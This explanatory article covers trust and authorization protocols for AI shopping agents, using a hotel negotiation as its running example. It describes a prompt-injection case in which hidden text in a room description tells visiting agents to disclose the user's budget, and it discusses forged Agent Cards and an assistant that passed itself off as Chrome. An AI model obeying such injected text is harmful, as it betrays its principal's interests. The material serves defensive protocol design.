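# Trust protocols for AI assistants that transact with each other

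## How AI assistants come to buy and bargain for people

An AI assistant is software that acts for a person in dealings with others. Most consist of a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser and a payment card. Since 2025, they have begun to search shops, fill carts, book travel and pay. Businesses use their own AI systems to answer enquiries and quote prices, so an assistant may be dealing with another AI system when it makes a purchase. Trust protocols are published message formats and rules that let two such systems check each other before they do business, even if their makers have never dealt with one another.

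An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. The *counterparty* is the other side of a negotiation or sale, whether a person, a firm or an agent acting for either. A *merchant agent* is an AI system that sells or bargains for a business.

### A hotel booking

Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a three-night hotel stay for at most $600. One hotel lists the stay at $630, but its manager would rather discount the room than leave it empty, and has authorized the hotel's merchant agent to accept as little as $495. The two agents negotiate and settle at $555.

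Each side's limit is its *reservation price*, the worst price it would accept. The user's is $600 and the hotel's is $495. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the agents are bargaining over how to divide that $105 range. At $555, the user pays $45 less than her limit and the hotel receives $60 more than its own. The user sees only the $75 discount from the list price, which is a poor guide to what the deal is worth to her. If the hotel had listed the stay at $700, the same deal would have looked much better to her but been worth the same.

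To book a hotel room, an assistant first turns the user's request into a task with dates, a place and a maximum price. It finds a hotel's merchant agent, opens a connection and sends a message asking for a rate. A language model on the hotel's side generates a reply based on that message, the hotel's instructions and whatever the booking system returns about vacant rooms. The reply becomes input for the assistant's model, and the exchange continues until one side accepts or ends it. Then the assistant pays and the merchant agent sends a confirmation. The user may see none of these steps before she gets the receipt.

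A traveler booking on a hotel's website sees a price, such as $630, that she can only accept or decline. The cancellation terms are in front of her, and she confirms the booking herself. Like an AI assistant, a travel site's program that queries the hotel through a fixed interface (an API) runs with no person watching, but programmers on both sides have agreed in advance what the messages can contain. The program sends dates and receives rates, and anything else produces an error, so the hotel cannot use a rate field to persuade the program to pay more. Messages between two language models have no such limits. The hotel's agent can offer breakfast instead of a discount, mention that only one room is left, or ask why the guest is coming to town. Bargaining requires this freedom, which also makes most of the trouble possible.

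Software that pays on its own is an old idea. In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the new part is combining it with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language. They grade autonomy in four levels. At level 0, the system only advises. At level 1, it carries out types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits. At level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions with periodic human review, and at level 3, people set only goals and constraints. The hotel booking, with one purchase and one price ceiling, is at level 1. Mao and colleagues worry mainly about levels 2 and 3, where people don't review each deal.

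### What each side needs to know

When the hotel receives a message from an unknown program, it first needs to know who sent it, since a message can name any company and any guest. The usual solution is a *digital signature*, a code that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who issued the message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing normally works on a *hash* of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does. Changing $555 to $565 in the booking terms, for example, produces a different hash. The user's side also needs proof of the hotel's identity, since a fraudster can set up a merchant agent for a hotel that does not exist. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk for Nordic merchants, expects assistants to be much less forgiving than people about a misspelled domain name or a missing tax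 number.

A genuine assistant may still lack permission to spend $555, so the hotel also needs to know what the assistant is allowed to do. Programs on the web commonly show permission with an *access token*, a string of characters that a service issues after the user logs in and agrees. The program attaches the token to its requests. Like a hotel key card, a token gives limited access until it expires, can be cancelled early, and usually works for whoever holds it. The common standard for such tokens is OAuth. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues that OAuth has shown that limited and revocable permission can work across the internet. He wants an equivalent for payments. One candidate is the *mandate*, a signed record of what a user has authorized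 an agent to buy or pay.

Assistants also rely on promises. The hotel's agent writes that it will hold a price of $555 until six o'clock and that the guest can cancel free of charge, so the guest's assistant stops looking elsewhere. A valid signature proves that the hotel's agent sent those words, but it doesn't make the hotel keep them. A promise becomes a *commitment* when breaking it brings a penalty or gives the other side a remedy, and that penalty or remedy has to come from outside the message.

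A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. The claim "one room left" may be false, and so may the assistant's reply that its user has a cheaper offer down the street.

Industry lists of trust problems tend to cover only the first two of these four questions, who is calling and what it may do. Birch tells merchants to ask which agent placed the order, for whom, and whether that person told it to. Shikiar requires verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and accountability to a real person who can withdraw that authority. These priorities make sense for people worried about card fraud, but they leave out much of what would worry someone who is bargaining.

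*Prompt injection* can compromise the exchange even when the identity and authority checks succeed. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably keep them apart. An attacker can therefore try to make an agent act against its principal's wishes by placing text where the agent will read it. For example, the hotel's room description might include a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing visiting agents to state their budget before asking for a rate. An assistant that complied would reveal the $600 figure, and the merchant agent would have little reason to offer a lower rate.

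The remaining question is whether the user's own assistant serves her. At $555 she is under her limit and probably pleased, but she cannot see that the hotel might have accepted $500. The assistant's maker may also have a financial stake in the purchase. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that Meta, whose Muse assistant is free to use, hopes that transaction fees from its agents' checkouts will offset the cost of running them. Such fees are not evidence that Muse steers anyone toward a purchase. But no proof from the hotel can settle whether an assistant serves its user, because the assistant could serve her badly even if the hotel were entirely honest.

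### The standards and their jobs

No single standard covers the whole booking. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes the field as a stack of protocols rather than a set of competing standards. That is mostly right, although two protocols compete directly in shopping and checkout.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a model to tools and data. The assistant could use it to read the user's calendar, and the merchant agent could use it to query the hotel's booking system.

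Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents built by different companies. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. Under A2A, an agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a file describing itself, its skills and its login requirements, which its maker can now sign. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organizations, but that count does not measure traffic between agents, which would be stronger evidence of adoption.

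In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which lets a store hand its checkout to an assistant such as ChatGPT. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), designed to work alongside A2A and MCP. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presents UCP as a common language for the places where people shop, the businesses that sell and the companies that process payments. Google also signed up the shop-software company Shopify. The Stack pointed out that OpenAI had promised to bring Shopify onto its own system.

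The abbreviation ACP can refer to more than one protocol. Mao and colleagues use it for an unrelated Agent Commerce Protocol from the blockchain platform Virtuals, and IBM had an Agent Communication Protocol until it merged into A2A in August 2025.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, handles authorization. It records the user's permission in mandates, so that a merchant or payment company can compare a purchase with what the user allowed. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, handles identity. An agent signs its web requests so that the merchant can tell it from other automated traffic.

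The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 for settling payments, naming it after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". A server answers an agent's request with that code and machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and sends the request again. Mao and colleagues describe its use for data feeds and computing services, which an agent can buy without first opening an account, though a hotel would more likely take a card.

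### How much agents buy

Published figures on AI shopping measure several different things, and headlines mix them up. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, a fraud-prevention company with a global network of merchants, distinguishes three of them. AI-referred traffic is people who click through to a shop from an assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are those the agent itself placed, and they are the only one of the three in which an assistant transacts.

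Counted that way, the trade is tiny. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, according to a *New York Times* figure cited by Landymore. Over the same period in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) gives daily totals that add up to about $41.5 billion in American online spending over the four days. Stripe's agent orders are roughly 0.05% of either total. Agents' true share of online shopping is presumably higher, since Stripe handles only some of their orders.

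Growth rates sound far more impressive. Agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify reported agent sales at 3.3 times the previous Black Friday's, though Ehsan (2026) notes in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that nobody has attached a dollar figure to them. The two multiples differ sixtyfold, probably because of what each company counted and how little of it there was a year earlier.

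Agents' share of all purchases would be a more useful measure. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports, citing Forter, that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. These shares seem inconsistent with Forter's published order sizes, which average $218 for agentic orders this season and $98 for direct purchases. If agents place 0.4% of orders, and their orders are more than twice the usual size, they should account for about 0.9% of the value, which is still below 1% but well above the reported 0.2%. Perhaps the two shares come from different sets of merchants.

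Much of this trade is only a few months old. Meta introduced Muse in September 2026, and in the last full week of November, Muse placed 53% of the orders made by AI agents on Forter's network, compared with 19% for xAI's Grok and 18% for ChatGPT. Birch reports that Meta told investors shopping was Muse's most common use and purchases averaged over $200, which is consistent with Forter's figure of $229 for Muse.

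Many more people use AI to browse than to buy. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. They have some reason for caution. Visa sent 22 personal agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Adobe found that visits to US retail sites from AI sources rose 91% on Cyber Monday from a year earlier, and that those visits ended in a purchase more often than others did. But AI assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites.

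*The Agent Advantage*, published by PYMNTS Intelligence in October 2026, reports that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping. However, none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently track an AI-driven visit through to a completed purchase.

The forecasts are for far larger sums. Before Cyber Week, the software company Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide, 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). That figure would include purchases shoppers made themselves after taking an AI recommendation. Shikiar cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that agentic commerce could orchestrate $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions globally by 2030. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports the National Retail Federation's finding that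 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend. This finding measures intentions, and it would include shoppers who planned only to ask for gift ideas.

AI agents placed 15% of their orders on Forter's network through stores' own web pages in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% in the week of November 23. The other 20% that week went through a commerce protocol such as ACP or UCP. Muse and Grok placed most of the web-page orders, browsing, filling in the forms and paying as a shopper would. Forter describes no haggling on either route, so the hotel booking is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice.

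An agent that operates a web page can bypass the merchant's protocol checkout, and to the store it looks like the automated traffic that anti-bot rules are meant to block. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents, while other retailers set different limits. Forter, which sells bot screening, advises merchants not to block all agents and to recognize those that sign their requests.

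## Proving which agent is calling and who stands behind it

When an assistant asks a hotel for a rate, the hotel may want to know which software sent the message, which company runs it, which guest it is working for, and how it has behaved before. People call all four "identity", but the hotel can know one without knowing the others. For example, it may be sure that a request came from Meta's Muse without knowing which user wants the room, or whether she failed to show up for her last three bookings.

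On its own, a digital signature shows only that the sender holds a particular secret key. Somebody has to vouch for the link between that key and a company or a guest, and the standards differ mainly in who does so. The standards prove very little about the software, because a company can switch to a new model and keep the same key, and its signatures will still be valid.

### Agent Cards and logins in A2A

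In A2A, the protocol for messages between agents from different companies, the agent that receives requests publishes an Agent Card, while the agent that sends them logs in and needs no card. In the hotel booking, the assistant learns about the hotel's merchant agent from its card, and the hotel learns about the assistant from its login.

These rules are in version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which was probably released in March 2026, the month given by the foundation that now hosts the protocol. Among secondary pages, specification.website's *A2A agent cards* also gives March, but *A2A Protocol*, a set of online notes, gives May.

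The assistant starts by fetching a file from a fixed place on the hotel's domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json. The file was called agent.json until July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so an assistant built from older instructions may look in the wrong place. Some registries also provide agent cards.

Every card must include the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where it takes messages, the formats it accepts and returns, and the optional features it supports. It must also list the agent's skills, each with an ID, a name, a description and tags. The hotel's card, for example, might list a skill called "quote room rate". According to specification.website, the provider, login methods and signatures are optional fields, so a card can be valid without naming the company behind the agent.

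The assistant reads the card before it has any reason to trust the hotel's agent, and everything it does next depends on the card. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, explains that someone who altered or replaced a card could send the assistant's messages to another server, drop the login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

The hotel signs its card so that the assistant can detect changes to it. It first leaves out the signature field and puts the rest of the card into a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that copies with the same content produce the same hash. It then signs the result and attaches the signature, the ID of the key it used and the address of a set of public keys. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the assistant fetches the key with that ID and checks the signature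 against its own standard-form copy of the card. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of an address.

A fraudster can still pass this check, because the address of the public key comes with the card. He can replace the whole card, sign it with his own key and supply his own address. The assistant therefore needs a rule about whose keys to accept, such as only those on the hotel's own domain. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, points out that whoever runs the assistant has to set that rule and decide what happens when the hotel withdraws a key. Hotels don't have to sign their cards. The specification recommends that assistants check any signature they find, but AG2's software does so only if the developer turns the check on.

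A valid signature on a hotel's card proves that the hotel published the list of skills, but not that the skills work. The hotel could sign a card listing a "cancel and refund" skill that has never worked, and the signature would still be valid. The assistant can't check by inspecting the hotel's agent, because A2A is designed to let agents work together without exposing their memory, plans or tools. It could test a skill by using it. Requesting a rate quote risks little, but testing a refund could mean losing the money paid for a booking.

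Once the assistant accepts the card, it logs in using one of the methods the card lists. A2A uses ordinary web login methods, and they prove different things.

An *API key* is a string of characters that the hotel issues, usually to the assistant's maker. The assistant sends it with every request. Anyone who copies the string can impersonate the assistant.

With OAuth, the assistant gets an access token from a login server that the hotel trusts. If the guest logged in and approved the request, the token identifies her account with the hotel. If the assistant's maker obtained the token in its own name, the hotel learns only who the maker is.

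*Mutual TLS* builds on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. Normally only the website presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, so the hotel knows which organization is calling, but not which guest the call is for.

Logins also keep customers' business separate. The specification requires an agent to show each caller only the tasks that caller is allowed to see, so one guest's assistant can't read another's negotiations.

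A2A does not supply the key, token or certificate, though, so the assistant has to get it beforehand, outside the protocol. That works for a travel company that deals with the same hotel chain every day, but not for an assistant that has just found the hotel.

### Signed web requests

Most agents don't use A2A to buy things anyway. They usually order through stores' ordinary web pages, which have no Agent Cards.

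Websites have long recognized automated visitors by their network addresses and by the *User-Agent header*, a line of text that names the browser or other program. Any program can put any name there. Network addresses are harder to fake, but they change, and many unrelated programs may share one.

*HTTP Message Signatures* lets the visitor sign its request instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2024. The visiting program signs selected parts of its request, such as the site's domain and the page it wants, along with the time. To check the signature, a shop needs the matching public key, which it can find using *Web Bot Auth*. Engineers at the network company Cloudflare proposed this method, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. The company that runs the program publishes its public keys at a fixed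 place on its own domain, and the program includes that domain in its request, so a shop can check a visitor it has never dealt with.

Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, using the same signatures. The main difference is that Visa keeps a directory of approved agents' keys, so the shop relies on Visa to decide which agents to approve. Each request has a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also attach payment details and data that helps the shop recognize a returning customer.

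When a signed request for the hotel's booking page arrives, the hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that screens its traffic, reads the key's ID and the time limits and rejects the request if it has expired. It then checks whether it has recently seen the request's *nonce*, a value meant to be used only once. A repeat suggests that someone has copied an old request. Next, it fetches the public key from the directory, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature. Because the signed text includes the domain, a dishonest shop that received a signed request could not reuse it at the hotel.

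If all of this succeeds, the hotel knows that the holder of a listed key sent this request to this site a short time ago. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison from an independent tracker, Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity but not the customer's permission. That is about right if "agent" means whoever controls the key. The signature also doesn't have to cover the text of a message, so a hotel that later wanted to prove that an assistant had accepted $555 would need a signature on those words.

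### The Personal Agent Protocol

On October 6, 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, to handle the customer's permission. At present, a company either blocks an assistant or lets it log in with the user's password, which lets it do anything the user can. Poppy's website uses a hotel to illustrate the levels of access in between. Any agent may search for rooms. It can see a guest's reservations once she has signed in, and book a room with her approval.

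The first specification, draft 0.1, came out on October 9. Under it, a company publishes a file called poppy.json that names the organization, its login server and the ways an agent can deal with it. The assistant then checks that the login server lists the company's domain. A fake hotel site that pointed to a real chain's login server would fail this check, because the chain's server would not list the fake domain.

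The assistant then opens a session with no user signed in. Charles (2026) describes in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* how his company's software for draft 0.1 handles this. The assistant has its own keys and signs a statement of which agent it is. Its session token is tied to a key, and it must prove with each request that it holds that key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. If the task needs the guest's account, she signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses how much access to give. Hotels may also let the assistant sign in with her password, and can limit what that login allows.

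poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) notes that draft 0.1 gave users a choice of only two levels, read-only or write. Version 1.0, which Sierra announced on November 13, is more flexible. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a detailed post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces a sample file with separate permissions for viewing orders, changing them and using saved addresses. The file marks changes to orders as irreversible. Signed approvals are still on the roadmap, so a business can see that a user gave an agent access but gets no signed record of what she agreed to buy.

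The protocol also has each side state whether a person or an AI is speaking. That may help a hotel's agent adapt its replies, but the statement is not evidence of who or what is speaking.

Sierra reports that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. More than 100 companies have joined as design partners. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on November 17, all four still had version 0.4 files, which are incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used them.

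The live services are also uneven. At Turkish Airlines, an agent can retrieve a booking with just the reservation code and the passenger's surname, but those details don't prove that the passenger sent the agent. Sierra also counts the lender Synchrony as an adopter, but its announcement describes Synchrony as exploring what agents might do.

Companies are backing several protocols at once. Stripe and Shopify support Poppy, and both had already joined Visa's protocol, as Dina (2026) notes in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. The customer-service companies Decagon and Instinct launched PACT, another protocol for customer consent, on the same day as Poppy. Instinct was a launch partner for both. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on Poppy's partner lists in October.

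### Two IETF drafts

*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an IETF draft from August, would give every agent its own cryptographic identity, so it would not need an API key from each service it visits. The draft criticizes API keys because the service has to copy a secret to wherever the agent runs, and someone eventually copies it somewhere it shouldn't be. Existing systems that avoid shared secrets work inside a single enterprise, but an assistant has to deal with outside companies.

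SD-Card, also a draft, applies *selective disclosure* to Agent Cards. An agent can reveal some fields of a signed card and withhold others, and the recipient can still check the signature on what it sees. A hotel could show its rates service to everyone and its corporate booking service only to known clients.

Neither is a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that even discussion in the OAuth working group does not mean the group has accepted a proposal.

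None of the established or proposed methods so far proves which model is running, and none carries a record of how an agent has behaved. They differ in what they reveal about the company and the user:

| Method | Side it identifies | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card (A2A) | Merchant agent | Whoever holds the signing key, if the assistant has reason to trust that key | Not applicable |
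| API key or mutual TLS (A2A login) | Assistant | The holder of the API key or certificate | Usually no |
| OAuth (A2A login) | Assistant | Whoever obtained the token | Yes, if she approved the token |
| Web Bot Auth | Assistant | The domain that publishes the key | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Assistant | The company in Visa's directory | Only through optional customer data |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Both | The assistant's provider and the business's domain | Yes, after she signs in |

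### Dishonest firms, banned agents and anonymous guests

Suppose a swindler registers a domain, sets up a merchant agent for a hotel that does not exist, and publishes a signed Agent Card. The card accurately describes an agent that quotes rates and takes bookings, and the key belongs to the domain. All the assistant's checks succeed, and the guest discovers only on arrival that there is no hotel.

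A signature helps somewhat because it ties fraud to a domain that other assistants can then refuse to deal with, but it can't show in advance that a firm is honest. Better evidence comes from someone who would lose money by being wrong about the firm, such as the bank that processes a hotel's card payments and may have to cover refunds.

A ban on an agent's key or domain is easy to evade, because a new key is free and a new domain costs a few dollars. Businesses could refuse all newcomers, but that would shut out honest new agents too. *Clawdentity* (2026), another IETF draft, ties each agent to exactly one human owner in a registry. A person may own several agents, so a ban on the owner could cover all of them. The ban would last only if the registry could stop the same person from signing up twice, which presumably means checking identity documents. With Visa's directory, a company that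 Visa had removed would need Visa's approval to return.

Neither arrangement helps much when a single user of a popular assistant causes the problem. A hotel that blocked Meta's key over one abusive guest would turn away all of Muse's other users.

Other guests have good reasons to stay anonymous, at least until they book. A hotel that recognizes someone who always takes the first price has little reason to offer her a discount. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, an assistant can ask about rates before the user signs in. Each company also receives a different ID for the same person, according to Charles, so two hotels can't match their records by ID, though they could still compare email addresses or card numbers. Muse prevents matching by card number by generating a new card for each purchase, PPC Land reports.

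None of this hides the guest from the maker of her assistant, which may see every hotel she considered and every price she turned down. The separate IDs also protect bad customers. A hotel can ban the ID of a guest who never shows up, but the next hotel will see a different ID.

### Assistants that look like ordinary browsers

An assistant can avoid all these checks by using a web browser and not identifying itself. That practice led to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

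Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, presented itself as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the assistant's visits from a customer's own. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's to enter password-protected accounts, and that Perplexity had broken laws against computer hacking by entering without Amazon's permission. Amazon also argued that an agent it couldn't identify put customers' data at risk.

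Perplexity replied that Comet acts only on the user's instructions and with her permission. On this view, the customer is using her own account through a tool she chose, and Amazon has no more right to forbid the tool than to choose her browser. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting people to shop for themselves because software doesn't look at advertisements.

In March 2026, a federal district court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from its site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on August 4, mainly because Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers as the hacking laws define it (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court held that the user, through the agent,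 was accessing the site. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its decision, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless". The court left the decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

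The court therefore identified the user, not the company behind the software, as the visitor under hacking law. It was ruling on a preliminary injunction, an order that applies only while a case is pending. That makes the result narrower than some coverage suggests, including Rijo's claim that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The decision did not end Amazon's suit, and it does not require Amazon to admit agents it detects. The reasoning may also be harder to apply to other assistants. Comet's browser runs on the user's computer, while Muse's runs in the cloud, where it is less obvious that the user is visiting the site.

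The ruling makes it harder to sue over an agent that passes for Chrome, which is already much harder to block than one that signs its requests. Assistant makers will have little reason to sign unless stores give signed agents something in return, such as a faster checkout or access to a customer's existing bookings.

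## Proving what the user authorized

A hotel may know that Muse sent a request, and which guest Muse works for, without knowing whether the guest agreed to spend $555. *Authority* is what a principal has permitted an agent to do, such as what it may buy, at what price and until when. *Intent* is what the principal actually wants. Suppose the guest wants a quiet room at the lowest price the hotel will accept, and permits Muse to spend up to $600 on a three-night stay. If Muse pays $600 for a room above the hotel bar, it has acted within its authority but against her intent.

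A login is only rough evidence of authority, because it leaves no signed record of what the user agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies such records, called mandates. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis by Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026). Google has since handed the specification to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups are to develop it further.

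### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The user's assistant is the *Shopping Agent*, and the hotel is the *Merchant*. The *Credential Provider* holds the user's payment methods, as a digital wallet does. The *Merchant Payment Processor* charges the card for the hotel. The *Trusted Surface* is the screen where the user reviews and approves what she is about to authorize. One company can play several of these roles.

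A language model may handle messages for any role except the Trusted Surface. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's designers assume nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the transaction, including the user's own assistant, as a potential attacker. If a model ran the approval screen, injected text could make it display $555 while collecting a signature for $600. The Trusted Surface therefore has to be ordinary software. It can be a separate part of the assistant's app, a wallet or banking app, or the user's phone or browser.

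All the checks must also run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The hotel can use a language model to negotiate the price, but it has to use a conventional program to check whether the mandate is valid.

There are two ways to sign a mandate for the user. In one, an outside issuer gives her a digital credential that works with many assistants, and her wallet signs with the credential's key. In the other, the assistant's maker signs with its own key after she approves, so a "user-signed" mandate may carry no signature from any key she holds, and the hotel has to trust that the maker asked her.

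### Booking with the user present

AP2 has two types of mandate. The *Checkout Mandate* shows the hotel what the assistant may buy. The *Payment Mandate* shows the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network what the assistant may pay. Either type can be *open*, setting limits, or *closed*, specifying one exact purchase. A user who is present approves closed mandates directly.

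Once the two agents agree on $555, the hotel writes the room, dates, price and cancellation terms into a checkout file and signs it. By signing, the hotel also promises to honor the booking. The assistant chooses one of the user's cards, drafts both mandates and sends them to the Trusted Surface. The user sees the $555 booking and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The Trusted Surface then signs the mandates and returns them to the assistant.

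Next, the assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase. The assistant passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. If the hotel's checks succeed, its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this booking and charges the card. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt recording success or an error.

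A hash links the payment to the booking. The Checkout Mandate contains the hash of the hotel's signed checkout file, and the Payment Mandate contains the same hash as its transaction ID. If the hotel changed the price or the room after the user approved, neither mandate would match the new file. For the same reason, a thief who copied the Payment Mandate could not use it to pay for someone else's stay.

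The hash also protects the user's privacy. The payment companies see the payee, the amount and the hash, but they don't need to know which room she booked. A company could otherwise hash likely bookings until one matched, so AP2 requires some random data in the hotel's signature or in the checkout file. Guessing the booking is then not enough to reproduce the hash.

When the user is there to approve the final price, much of this machinery is optional. AP2 notes that an ordinary web checkout can often do the same job.

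### Booking while the user is away

Suppose the guest wants her assistant to keep negotiating while she is on a flight. Before leaving, she approves two open mandates. The open Checkout Mandate lists the hotels and rooms she would accept. The open Payment Mandate sets the $600 limit and can also restrict the payee, the card and the payment date. The Payment Mandate also includes a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so the assistant can't spend the $600 on something else.

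Both open mandates must contain the assistant's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in the AP2 documentation last one hour, which would not cover a long flight.

When the agents settle at $555, the hotel signs the checkout as before. This time the assistant drafts the two closed mandates and signs them with its own secret key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of its open mandate, and the assistant sends the two together. The recipient can then confirm that the user approved limits for the holder of a particular key, that this key signed the $555 purchase, and that the purchase is within those limits. Someone who stole an open mandate but not the secret key could not spend anything.

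| Party | Checks in both modes | Further checks when the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | The Checkout Mandate has a valid signature, and its hash matches the hotel's latest checkout file | The assistant's key matches the open mandate, and the hotel and room are on the user's lists |
| Credential provider and card network | The Payment Mandate has a valid signature | The assistant's key matches the open mandate, and the amount, payee and card are within the user's limits |
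| Payment processor | The payment token belongs to this checkout | The payment also matches the open Checkout Mandate |

If a hotel cannot tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final booking herself.

The $600 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment side, so the hotel does not need to see it. This matters in a negotiation because $600 is the most the user will pay. The assistant also has to use selective disclosure, so it can prove to a hotel that the hotel is on the user's list without revealing which rivals are on it. But AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor or credential provider, and a hotel that did so could learn the ceiling. It would already have signed the $555 checkout by then, but it could keep the figure for the guest's next visit.

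The standard limits are fairly crude. An open Checkout Mandate can restrict the merchants and list the allowed items by product ID. AP2 has no standard limit for the dates of a stay, the cancellation terms or the noise from the bar. To use product IDs instead, the hotel would have to give each combination of room and dates its own ID, and the assistant would have to find suitable ones before the user left. Listing product IDs suits a shopper waiting for a particular pair of shoes to drop below $100, one of the documentation's examples. In another, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000, but no standard limit covers the seats' location. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognize one must treat the check as failed.

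Even the price ceiling leaves room for error. The documentation defines it as a whole number of cents, so $600 is 60000, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied that format and wrote 600.00 for $600 could set a ceiling of $6.

### One purchase at a time

The checks on a booking do not reveal what else the assistant has bought. While the guest is on her flight, her assistant could sign a $555 booking at one hotel and a $540 booking at another, using the same open mandates. Both prices are under $600, so both bookings could succeed, and she would owe $1,095.

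AP2 therefore forbids an assistant to present another open mandate, or the same one again, until it has a signed receipt rejecting the previous attempt. If the first hotel replies that the room has gone, the assistant can try the second, but if the first accepts, it has to stop. It can still ask several hotels for prices at once, because the rule applies only when it presents a mandate. If a hotel never replied, the assistant would have no booking and couldn't try another hotel.

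The rule is hard to enforce from outside, since neither hotel sees the other's receipts. Responsibility for following it falls mainly on the assistant, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. The documentation addresses this by having ordinary code inside the assistant control the signing key and keep the receipts where the language model can't alter them. Credential providers may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. That seems too lenient, since a provider asked to pay for both bookings would be well placed to notice the problem.

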